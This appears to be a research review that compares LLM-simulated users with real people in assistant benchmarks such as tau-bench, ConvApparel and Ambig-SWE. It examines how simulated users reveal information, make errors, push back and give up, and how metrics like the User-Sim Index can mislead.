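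This example mainly shows a difference in wording, though Zhou and colleagues present it as front-loading. Both users waited until the assistant asked for their details, then gave the same name and ZIP code. The bare fragment may have caused the assistant's error, or the error may have been a chance one that would not recur in another run. One pair of conversations isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

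### Comparisons with recorded conversations

The participants in τ-bench were acting, but *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used messages from people who had their own reasons for writing. The messages came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers gave a simulator a person's first message and the chatbot's response, and asked it to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would not reply. The main experiment used 2,000 English conversations, nine models and 46 prompts, and produced 828,000 simulated responses.

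They compared each simulated message with the real one on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style, such as length, typing errors and politeness. For most of these they calculated a correlation across conversations. A high correlation for length means the simulator wrote longer messages where people did. Correlation doesn't detect a constant difference, since a simulator that always wrote three times as many words as the person would get a perfect correlation. It therefore complements the averages from τ-bench, which can match even if the simulator and the people are brief in different conversations.

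The average correlations were well under 0.5 for every group of measures, but the task is hard for people too. When twelve of the researchers tried it, they did better than the models on grammar but no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. Most of the low correlations therefore show that it is hard to predict what a particular stranger will type next, and they are only weak evidence that simulated messages are unlike human ones.

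The simulators were clearly less likely than people to stop writing. In 62% of the 2,000 conversations, the person sent nothing after the chatbot's first response. The simulators stopped only 1 to 13% of the time, depending on the model, while the researchers predicted a stop in about half of the cases they judged. We can't tell from the recordings why people left. Some had presumably got what they wanted, and others may have kept an unanswered question to themselves. In both cases, a simulator that nearly always writes another message gives the assistant another chance to respond.

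In a further analysis of 100,000 conversations, the simulators' messages were more like the real ones when the person's first message was polite, long, inoffensive and free of typing errors, which is how the models themselves write. The match was worse when people wrote carelessly or asked about programming. Later simulated messages, up to the eleventh turn, were no closer to the real ones, even though the simulator had been given more of the conversation.

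Ivey and colleagues also tested versions of three models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. If that training were the main reason simulators write unlike people, these versions should have done better. They were somewhat better at ending conversations, but no better in style. So assistant training may explain less than it first appears to, at least for predicting a person's next message.

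*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found a larger gap in conversational search, where a user looks for information over several messages. Its role-playing simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, while humans averaged 12.8. None of the simulated messages were very short, while 5% of the human ones were.

They then used the messages as search queries and compared the top five passages each retrieved. The simulated and human queries almost never retrieved the same passages, with an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap could never reach 1, because even two people with the same need would phrase it differently. A simulator fine-tuned on the human messages, which was hard to tell from a person, reached only 0.17, though that is still far above 0.01.

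The organisers of a research competition wrote the "real user" messages here, so the comparison shows how a simulator differs from experts writing as users. Members of the public searching for themselves might be briefer or more confused.

### What vagueness does to an assistant's score

In the search study, the difference changed the results. Zerhoudi and colleagues scored the retrieved passages from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant passages near the top. On 116 turns from the harder of two collections, the human messages averaged 0.016, and the simulator's averaged 0.136 higher. The human messages found nothing relevant on 86% of these turns, but the simulator's messages found something relevant on 57% of those failed turns. This is probably because people rely on the earlier conversation to fill in what they leave out, while the simulator spells it out. A developer who tested the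 search system only with the simulator would miss most of these failures.

A simulator told to be brief averaged nine words per message, fewer than people, but still scored 0.087 too high. On the easier collection, where human queries worked better, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no detectable error. The simulator was therefore misleading mainly where people had trouble, and message length alone predicted this poorly.

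Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the effect of incomplete requests. They split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first piece is only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. The others contain the remaining facts. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, reveals at most one piece per message.

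If the user gives the target and the rate of 20 snowballs an hour but leaves out the melting, the assistant may answer three hours. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the user later mentions the melting, the assistant has to discard its first answer and recalculate.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instruction came in pieces instead of all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The models kept about 95% of their original scores when they received all the pieces together as a list, so splitting the instruction did not itself cause the drop.

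The assistants also became less consistent. Their best runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that assistants often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then built on it after learning it was wrong. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once, because new sentences didn't change the translation of earlier ones.

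Newer models still have this weakness. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five did worse when the instructions came in pieces, by amounts that depended on the model and the task.

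Li and colleagues also tested the explanation that assistants are misled by their own early answers. They replaced all the assistant's earlier responses with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early answers lowered the score substantially in some conversations, but they account for a small part of the average loss.

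The effect is not universal. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when it heard the pieces one at a time and 70.0% when it heard the original instruction, though it scored highest, 81.6%, when it heard all the pieces at once. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely remove the weakness, at least in small models. How much a front-loading simulator inflates an assistant's score therefore depends on the assistant.

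### Assistants that don't ask

An assistant can make up for a vague request by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied this by asking a coding assistant to fix 500 software problems, taken from real reports, under three conditions. In the first, the assistant received the full report. In the second, it received a vague summary written by GPT-4o and could not ask questions. In the third, it received the summary but had to question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who had the full report.

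Every model did worst with the summary alone and best with the full report. Asking questions raised the number of problems solved by as much as 74% over the summary alone. When the models could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a person reporting a problem often wouldn't know. This information helped most of the models when they asked for it, so the gains may be somewhat larger than they would be with a real user.

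The assistants often asked nothing unless the researchers required it. In a second experiment, each assistant received either a full report or a summary and was free to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 3.5 for 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder for all of them. Qwen 3 Coder still asked none when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found similar behaviour in assistants that research a topic and write a report. Even when they recognised that a request was unclear, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

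A simulated user that gives every detail at the start would hide this fault, because Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 perform about equally well on the full reports. A user who left out an important detail would do better with the model that sometimes asks questions.

The experiments by Laban and colleagues and by Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used simulated users, so they show that missing information can hurt an assistant's performance, but not how much it does so with people. Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem, because their simulated users never gave up or misunderstood a term, and always supplied every detail in the end. That reasoning is fair, but other parts of the design tend to exaggerate the problem. If an assistant asks for three facts at once, a person can give all three, whereas the simulated user could reveal only one at a time. Laban and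 colleagues acknowledge that revealing information in such small pieces may be unrealistic. Without a human comparison, it isn't clear which errors are larger.

### Vague about the same things?

If simulators say too much, a benchmark's designers can limit what they reveal. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant asks a question that matches it. In *MultiVerse* (2026), human annotators choose what to leave out, typically one detail per task, and the simulator supplies it when asked. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from a complete task and gives the simulator a list of what is missing. These methods keep the simulator from giving these details up front and make it easy to check whether an assistant asks, but the designers decide what is vague, rather than users.

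Simulated users could leave out as many details as people do and still be misleading if they leave out different ones. Suppose a customer wants to return one of two lamps. People always give the order number, but in 40% of conversations they forget to say which lamp. Simulated users always name the lamp, but leave out the order number 40% of the time. The assistant can look up the order number from the customer's name and ZIP code, but it can't look up which lamp the customer means. Never asking questions wouldn't hurt the assistant's results with simulated users, but it would often lead the assistant to return the wrong lamp for people.

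The most direct evidence comes from *Ambig-SWE*, which suggests that language models and people leave out different details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries with real reports that human reviewers had marked as too vague. The real reports contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem, as well as half-finished sentences. GPT-4o tended to remove the code and error messages. A programmer who writes a poor report may paste in the error and forget to explain what should have happened, whereas GPT-4o was more likely to keep the explanation and drop the error. However, some real reports were as bare as the summaries. GPT-4o had also been asked to shorten a text, and it might leave out different things when playing a user in conversation.

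None of these studies compares, detail by detail, what people and simulators leave unsaid in the same task. Zhou and colleagues' recordings would allow a first attempt, since participants and simulators worked from identical instructions. Researchers could list the details in each instruction and note when each user first mentioned them, if at all, and whether the assistant had to ask. Because only three people did each task, the researchers would have to pool similar details, such as order numbers or second choices, across tasks.

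## Do simulated users make mistakes, object and give up, as people do?

Simulated users make mistakes, but often different ones from people. People misread instructions, forget conditions and accept wrong answers. Simulated users sometimes do the same, but they also invent facts, end conversations before the assistant has finished, and occasionally start writing as if they were the assistant. With a bad assistant, they tend to stay polite and keep going for longer than people do. It is less clear whether they object less often, because researchers have mostly counted words that suggest an objection and haven't checked what users did after the assistant made a mistake.

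### Errors peculiar to simulators

An assistant has to cope with customers who forget a condition or misread a message, so a good test should include these mistakes about as often as they occur in real conversations. Simulators can also make mistakes that customers wouldn't. Zhou and colleagues found that the fine-tuned simulator UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. If a conversation fails after a mistake like that, the failure isn't evidence against the assistant.

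*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) checked how often simulators go wrong. Two people reviewed each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the assistant. They looked for messages that broke the simulator's rules or the task's instructions, misused a tool, or didn't follow naturally from the conversation. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

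| Tasks | Conversations | Errors of any kind | Critical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Technical support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The simulator made 67 errors in the retail and airline conversations. In 30 of these errors it broke the conversation format, for example by ignoring the turn-taking rules, which usually did no harm. In 17 it invented or misstated a detail, such as the payment method or the status of an order. In 15 it left out something the instruction required, and in five it ended the conversation too soon. Most of the critical errors were omissions or early endings.

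In one retail conversation, the assistant asked the customer to confirm changes to an order. The simulator confirmed them and, in the same message, sent the marker that ends the conversation, so the assistant never made the changes. A real customer who closed the chat after saying yes would still get the new order. In an airline conversation, the simulator made a mistake that a person could easily have made. It was instructed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but it asked the assistant to search for other flights instead.

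If critical errors by the simulator make 12% of retail conversations impossible to complete successfully, even a perfect assistant can score at most 88%. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the retail tasks, so if the reviewed conversations were typical, the simulator caused nearly half of the model's failures. This estimate is rough because it is based on just six critical errors.

The effect on measured consistency could be larger. If the simulator had an independent 12% chance of making a critical error in each run, a perfect assistant would succeed in all eight runs on only 36% of tasks (0.88⁸). If the errors always fell on the same 12% of tasks, it would succeed in all eight runs on the other 88%. The true figure is probably in between, so a low pass^8, the share of tasks solved in all eight runs, may partly reflect an inconsistent simulator.

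The technical-support tasks had fewer errors because the simulated user has a mock phone. When the assistant asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulator uses a tool to check the phone's status rather than making up an answer. In all eight errors on these tasks, the simulator asked for a human agent and ended the conversation before the assistant could arrange the transfer.

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes a way to automate such checks. A language model splits the user's goal into parts and updates each part's status after every exchange. A preference counts as "misaligned" until the user expresses it. The user's profile and rules of behaviour start as "aligned", but one violation makes them misaligned for the rest of the conversation. Tasks move from incomplete to attempted to complete. If Mia Li's three bags counted as a preference,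 they would have stayed misaligned to the end, although her conversation earned the full reward.

Both methods measure how well a simulator follows instructions, not how closely it resembles a person. They count a forgotten condition as an error, even though people forget conditions too. A simulator that passed every check would be more reliable than today's, but it would probably make fewer mistakes than real customers. The mock phone has the same drawback, because a real customer might look at the wrong icon or misreport what the screen shows.

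### Who causes the failures?

To compare simulated users' errors with people's, Seshadri and colleagues took 45 failed conversations from each group, matched for task difficulty, and decided by hand who had caused each failure.

| Cause of the failure | People | Simulated users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Assistant | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

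They attribute the higher share of user errors among people to ambiguity, misunderstandings and requests that people carried out only in part. Because the samples are small, the 22-point gap in the user's share has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. It is fairly clear that the share is higher among people, but not by how much.

A developer who saw only the simulated conversations could overestimate how much a better assistant would raise the success rate with people. If the labelled failures are typical of the whole study, the assistant causes about 24 of the 50 failures in every 100 conversations with simulated users, but about 13 of the 55 failures in every 100 conversations with the American participants. Fixing all of these assistant errors would raise the success rate from 50% to 74% with simulated users, but only from 45% to about 59% with people.

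The simulated failures might also lead the developer to work on the wrong improvement, making the assistant better at carrying out clear requests. The human failures would suggest helping it catch users' mistakes instead, for example by reading back the whole request before making a change it can make only once.

The assistant also made different kinds of errors with simulated users than with people. It omitted required information or got it wrong in 31.4% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 12.2 to 23.6% for the different groups of people. This is surprising, since simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages and people in 9.8%. But the assistant took unnecessary actions less often with simulated users, in 5.6% of conversations compared with 7.6 to 13.3% with people. That fits the finding about user errors, because a customer who asks for the wrong thing will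 often get an action that the answer key doesn't include.

Because the participants were acting, they could misread an instruction about somebody else's order, which probably inflated their share of the errors. But acting can also hide errors, because the instructions gave participants correct facts about their orders, while real customers may misremember what they bought or be wrong about the shop's rules. It would help to label misreadings of the instructions separately from mistakes a real customer could also make, such as overlooking an error in the assistant's summary.

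The results also depend on how researchers assign blame. In their own review of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues attributed 36 of 40 failures with simulated users to the assistant, while Seshadri and colleagues attributed about half to the assistant in their review. The difference may be partly because Yao and colleagues blamed the assistant even when the simulated customer had chosen the wrong lamp.

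### Objecting to a mistake

Zhou and colleagues give an example of people and simulators reacting differently when something goes wrong. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. The person playing the customer gave a reservation number that turned out to be for a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They told the assistant it was the wrong reservation and gave another number. When the assistant asked them to confirm the changes, they refused and repeated, "Wrong reservation".

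The assistant told GPT-4o, which was playing the same customer, that one reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas. GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which number was right, and told the assistant to add three bags to that reservation anyway. Zhou and colleagues present the example as a reaction to the assistant's error, although the person had supplied the first wrong number. The example still shows a simulator approving a change to a reservation just after being told it was for a different trip.

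Zhou and colleagues used a program to search users' messages for certain words and phrases. It counted expressions such as "instead", "on second thought" or "let's try" as a change of approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages and CoSER-8B, a model specialised in playing characters, in 16.5%, compared with 8.4% for people. People used more accusatory language. One wrote "This is ridiculous" and asked why the assistant couldn't just waive the fees.

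These counts do not show how users react to mistakes because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, they cover all of a user's messages, whether or not the assistant had just made an error. A customer who asks for a red suitcase "instead" of a blue one can be counted as changing approach without having done so. Longer messages are also more likely to contain one of the listed phrases, and GPT-4o wrote far fewer very short messages than people did. The difference also doesn't hold for every model. On the 50 tasks that Zhou and colleagues ran with GPT-5-mini, the simulator changed its approach in 8% of its messages, and people did so in 12% of theirs.

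Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative simulators make the test easier, which is true when a real user would lose patience or press the assistant until it broke the airline's rules. But cooperation makes the test harder when the assistant is about to change the wrong reservation and an objection would stop it. Suppose an assistant makes a correctable mistake in 20% of conversations. If people catch half of these mistakes and simulated users catch a quarter, the assistant's success rate will be five points lower with simulated users than with people. So the effect of missing pushback on the score depends on how often the assistant and the customer are each wrong.

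There is little direct evidence on how often people accept bad advice. As described earlier, participants judged most of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. Faulty answer keys may explain some of these, but in others the participants may not have noticed the assistant's mistake. If so, people also accept wrong results fairly often, and a simulator that objected to every error would be unrealistic.

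In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people's answers often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, and simulated patients named relevant conditions far more often. People therefore seem to have made less use of good advice than simulated patients did, though it is unclear whether they rejected it, overlooked it or couldn't tell it from the other suggestions.

### Shopping with a bad assistant

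A more direct test is to give people and simulated users the same bad assistant. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) did this for online clothes shopping in *ConvApparel*, using one good assistant and one deliberately bad one. They randomly assigned about 80% of the shopping tasks to the good assistant. The 897 participants had 4,146 conversations without being told which assistant they were using. They shopped for items such as shoes or coats to suit their own taste, so they had no detailed script to misread.

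The bad assistant was prompted to misinterpret keywords slightly, dwell on the least important requirement and add irrelevant facts, and it had a worse search system. When one customer asked for black heels for a wedding, the assistant asked whether the customer planned to dance the night away and offered a fact about brides who wear black shoes. After the customer ruled out straps, it mentioned the height of the tallest heels ever recorded.

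After each conversation, participants marked how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration more often with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1) and satisfaction less often (0.23 against 0.38). The share who found something they would buy was 10.8% lower with the bad assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most conversations with either assistant ended within three turns, and those with the bad assistant ended slightly sooner.

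Meshi and colleagues then had three kinds of simulator talk to the same assistants, all based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, with instructions to quit if it became too annoyed and a warning that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each assistant.

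They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare simulated users with people. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical. If 80% of people but only 10% of simulated users had finished by the third turn, the distance for conversation length would be at least 0.70. The last row below compares two groups of people who used the good assistant and indicates how much difference to expect by chance.

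| Distance from people | Number of turns | Accepting an item | Rejecting an item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only, bad assistant | 0.872 | 0.201 | 0.115 |
| With human examples, bad assistant | 0.542 | 0.103 | 0.024 |
| Fine-tuned, bad assistant | 0.673 | 0.075 | 0.108 |
| Other people, good assistant | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

The largest difference by far is in conversation length. People usually stopped within three turns, so the prompted simulator, with a distance of 0.872, almost certainly kept going much longer. The differences in accepting and rejecting items are small by comparison, and some are no larger than those between two groups of people. General complaints also hardly differed, with distances of about 0.02 for all three simulators. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google blog post also titled *ConvApparel*, describe the prompted simulator as "unnaturally polite and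 patient" with the bad assistant, even though it was told to quit when annoyed.

The other two simulators adapted better. Meshi and colleagues also tested versions that were given only human conversations with the good assistant. When talking to the bad assistant, these versions expressed more frustration and accepted fewer items, as people did, so they had learned something more general than how people respond to one assistant.

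People often didn't show their frustration in what they wrote. When a language model judged frustration from the transcripts, its ratings agreed only weakly with the participants' own reports (a correlation of 0.168, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.12. A simulated user that openly expresses anger may therefore be less realistic than one that writes "ok" and ends the conversation.

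The study tested only one kind of bad assistant, in one type of shop. The participants also knew they were using an experimental prototype that might perform poorly, which may have made them more forgiving than ordinary customers. They might also have been more frustrated if they had needed the shoes. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) has since collected a second set of conversations using the same procedure.

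### Friction in everyday conversations

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which people had their own reasons for asking. Its evaluation framework, realsim, includes 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, such as travel planning, mental health, job applications and songwriting. In each, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. The researchers gave a simulator a short summary of the task and had it talk to GPT-4o-mini.

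They tested UserLM and three general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3). Each general-purpose model played either "a human user" or a person invented to fit the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. A language model then labelled the feedback in each user message, using labels such as praise, criticism, a request to try again, a request for clarification and no feedback.

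The simulated users generally gave much more praise than real users did, expressed more joy and revealed more about themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users cause less friction, meaning the misunderstandings, missing context and negative reactions that make a conversation harder for the assistant. They measured the difference in feedback as the percentage of labels that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real one. It was about 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 25 to 28% for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, but only 6.7% for UserLM.

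Giving the simulator a more detailed character barely changed these figures. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was 45.4% with the generic character and 45.3% with the detailed one. UserLM had an advantage because its developers trained it on WildChat, one of the two collections the real conversations came from.

A simulator can make as many language errors as people do and still be much easier to please. An automatic grammar checker found possible errors at a rate of about 9.2 in real users' messages, compared with 2 in those of GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 with the generic character. GPT-5.2 with the same character had a rate of 9.9, but its feedback still differed from real users' by 27.5%.

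The assistants may explain part of the difference in praise. The real conversations were mostly with older chatbots, which may have given people more to complain about than GPT-4o-mini gave the simulators. Running the simulators with the original chatbots would remove this problem. The framework is also a weak test of whether users give up, because Liu and colleagues made the simulators continue until the fourth turn and stopped them after the tenth. They also excluded real conversations in which the person gave up before the fourth turn.

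### Giving up

The best evidence on abandonment comes from recorded conversations that people were free to leave. In the WildChat conversations studied by Ivey and colleagues, people stopped writing far more often than simulators did, though some of those people had surely got what they wanted. *ConvApparel* is more informative on this point because its participants reported how they felt. In that study too, a prompted simulator stayed much longer than people did.

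Simulators sometimes leave too early. In the retail conversation, the simulator confirmed an order and ended the chat because it misjudged when the task was finished. A frustrated customer, by contrast, leaves because continuing no longer seems worthwhile. A simulator could therefore end conversations as often as people do, but end ones that people would have continued.

If simulated users never give up, this can change which assistant looks better. Suppose a thorough assistant asks ten questions and a quicker one asks three, and they succeed 90% and 75% of the time when the user stays to the end. With simulated users who never leave, the thorough assistant scores 15 points higher. If 5% of real users leave at each question, 60% will stay for all ten questions and 86% will stay for all three. The thorough assistant will then succeed with 54% of people and the quicker one with 64%.

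A fixed chance of leaving is still too simple. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used simulated users with a simple model of impatience to train an assistant to ask questions. When people used the trained assistant, they answered fewer questions, which the model had not been designed to capture. The paper suggests that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough, and continue if something important is still missing. If so, a simulator would need to track what the assistant has understood as well as how many questions it has asked.

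### Making simulated users difficult on purpose

*AgentWorld* (2026) lets developers make simulated users more difficult by setting five personality traits to values between 0 and 1 and adding others, such as patience. A user with very low agreeableness and very high neuroticism is confrontational and emotional. A developer can fill a test with such users to find faults that polite ones would not expose.

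Barres and colleagues also tested different descriptions of the simulated user in the technical-support tasks. Their "easy" user was a 41-year-old office administrator who was patient and confirmed each step. The "hard" user was a 64-year-old retired librarian who got flustered, interrupted with anxious questions and gave information only when asked. Assistants generally did better with the easy user. But when the simulator had no description, assistants did about as badly as with the hard user, or worse.

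We therefore can't tell from the description how difficult a user will be. Barres and colleagues assigned the descriptions to the 114 tasks at random, so each covered only about 38 tasks. Some of the difference may come from the tasks. The descriptions may also rely on stereotypes. In the retail study by Seshadri and colleagues, speakers of Standard American English aged 55 and over succeeded slightly more often than those under 35, although the opposite was true for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

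Based on the differences they had found, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to push back, show frustration after errors, express uncertainty and reveal information gradually. On the same 50 tasks, the share of messages with emotional words fell from 1.3%, which matched people, to 0.7%. This fall could easily be chance, since it would be from five messages to three if each conversation had about eight user messages. But the prompt clearly failed to produce the frustration they had asked for. Changes of approach fell from 8% to 6%, further from the human figure of 12%. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, though people used them in only 6% of messages. The gap between simulated and human success rates also widened, with the ECE rising from 0.18 to 0.29.

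However convincing simulated confrontational customers are, a test is realistic only if they appear as often as they do in practice. Suppose an assistant succeeds with 80% of calm customers and 50% of confrontational ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a success rate of 65%. If only 5% of real customers are confrontational, the true rate is 78.5%. The test with equal numbers is useful for finding faults, but its score would be further from the true rate than the 80% from a test with only calm customers.

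The simulated behaviour also has to match that of real people with the same trait. An impatient person may skip a question or leave, while a simulator told to be impatient may write long complaints and answer every question. Researchers can check this by running the same scenarios with people and recording their personalities. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) did this alongside simulated users with high and low agreeableness.

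## How is a simulator's likeness to people measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Researchers measure how closely a simulator resembles people by counting features of the messages, training a program to tell real messages from simulated ones, asking a judge to pick out the human, calculating how well a model predicts what people wrote, or comparing the whole range of behaviour. Each method can show that a simulator differs from people, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it resembles them. Even a program that writes nonsense could score well on some measures, and simulators that do well on one measure often do badly on another.

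### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their results into one number from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). It has six parts, four of which describe behaviour:

- Communication style (D1) covers message length, polite words, dashes and similar features.
- Information pattern (D2) covers front-loading, identifiers and the length of messages, including the opening one.
- Clarification (D3) covers words of doubt and certainty, and three kinds of question, including challenges such as "are you sure?"
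- Error reaction (D4) covers emotional words, accusations and changes of approach.

For each feature, they compare the simulator's average, M, with the human average, H, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

A simulator scores 100 on a feature when its average equals the average for people. In τ-bench, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, so GPT-4o scores 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) × 100 = 6.7 on that feature. The score for each part is the average of its feature scores.

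The fifth part is outcome calibration, (1 − ECE) × 100. The sixth, Eval, compares the simulator's answers to the questionnaire about the assistant with people's answers. Zhou and colleagues put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, take the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap between the two, and calculate (1 − MAE) × 100. The index is the plain average of the six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

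| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | USI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
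| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, scored highest of the 31 simulators at 76.0, well below the human reference of 92.7. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the index against the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. More capable models were reliably better simulators only in OpenAI's GPT series, where scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

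A simulator's total USI can hide how well it predicts the assistant's success rates, which is what a developer most needs to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted these rates as well as another group of people did, and GPT-3.5-turbo predicted them worse than any other simulator. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo has the higher USI, because outcomes count for only a sixth of the total and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style and reactions were less like people's. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and recommend reporting its parts separately.

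The Dice formula also lets small differences in rare behaviours change the score a lot, because it depends on the ratio of the two averages, not the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a simulator with two prompts on 50 tasks. People asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages. With the standard prompt, the simulator never did so and scored 0. With the second prompt, it did so in 1.0% of messages and scored 89.

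The human reference may be slightly too high as well. A one-step difference on a five-point question lowers the score for that question by 25 points, so a rating score of 97.4 would mean that two people differed by one step on only about one answer in ten. That seems unlikely for strangers who had separate conversations with the assistant. The 97.4 may come from comparing groups' average ratings, in which case it can't be compared with the simulators' scores. If the human rating score were 78.3, the same as the best simulator's, the human USI would be about 89.5.

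### A high score without any likeness

The USI's four behavioural parts count words and patterns without checking whether a message makes sense. A simple program could therefore score well by writing messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, adding "please" or "thanks" to 15.3% of messages, and inserting "maybe" at the human rate, whatever the assistant had asked. If it matched every feature, it could even score higher than a real group of people, who average 91.7 on these parts when compared with one another. This is because the program can be set to the overall human average, from which any one group differs by chance.

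The other two parts might not expose such a program. Suppose it scored 95 on each behavioural part and 78 for ratings, about the same as the best simulator, but the assistant never succeeded with it. People succeeded 63.6% of the time, so the ECE would be about 0.636 and the outcome score about 36. The program's USI would still be about 82, six points above the best simulator's.

A program doesn't have to understand the conversation to get a decent rating score either, because guesses near the middle of people's ratings keep the MAE low. Suppose four people rate their conversations 3, 4, 4 and 5 out of 5. Answering 4 every time gives an average error of half a step, or a score of 87.5. Answering 4, 3, 5 and 4 matches the people's mix of ratings, but each answer is off by one step, so the score is 75. A good rating score therefore doesn't show that a simulator can tell good conversations from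 bad ones.

The word counts are still useful. A simulator that almost never writes a short message differs from people in that respect, and a developer who isn't trying to game the index can use it to notice this. The risk of a misleading score grows once developers train or select simulators to score well, since matching the word counts is easier than behaving like a customer.

### Telling real messages from simulated ones

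A classifier would soon learn to recognise the nonsense program's messages, because it can detect patterns that nobody thought to count. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes the usual procedure, the classifier two-sample test. Researchers mix real and simulated data, train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and test it on the rest. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Higher accuracy means the two kinds of data overlap less.

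But the classifier may rely on a difference that doesn't affect the assistant. In the 50-task test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59% of its messages, and people used one in 1.7% of theirs. With equal numbers of messages from each, the rule "if it has a dash, it's simulated" would be right 79% of the time. Removing the dashes would make the simulator harder to detect, but the assistant would probably respond the same way. Low accuracy can also mislead, because a classifier that is too simple or was trained on too few examples may miss real differences.

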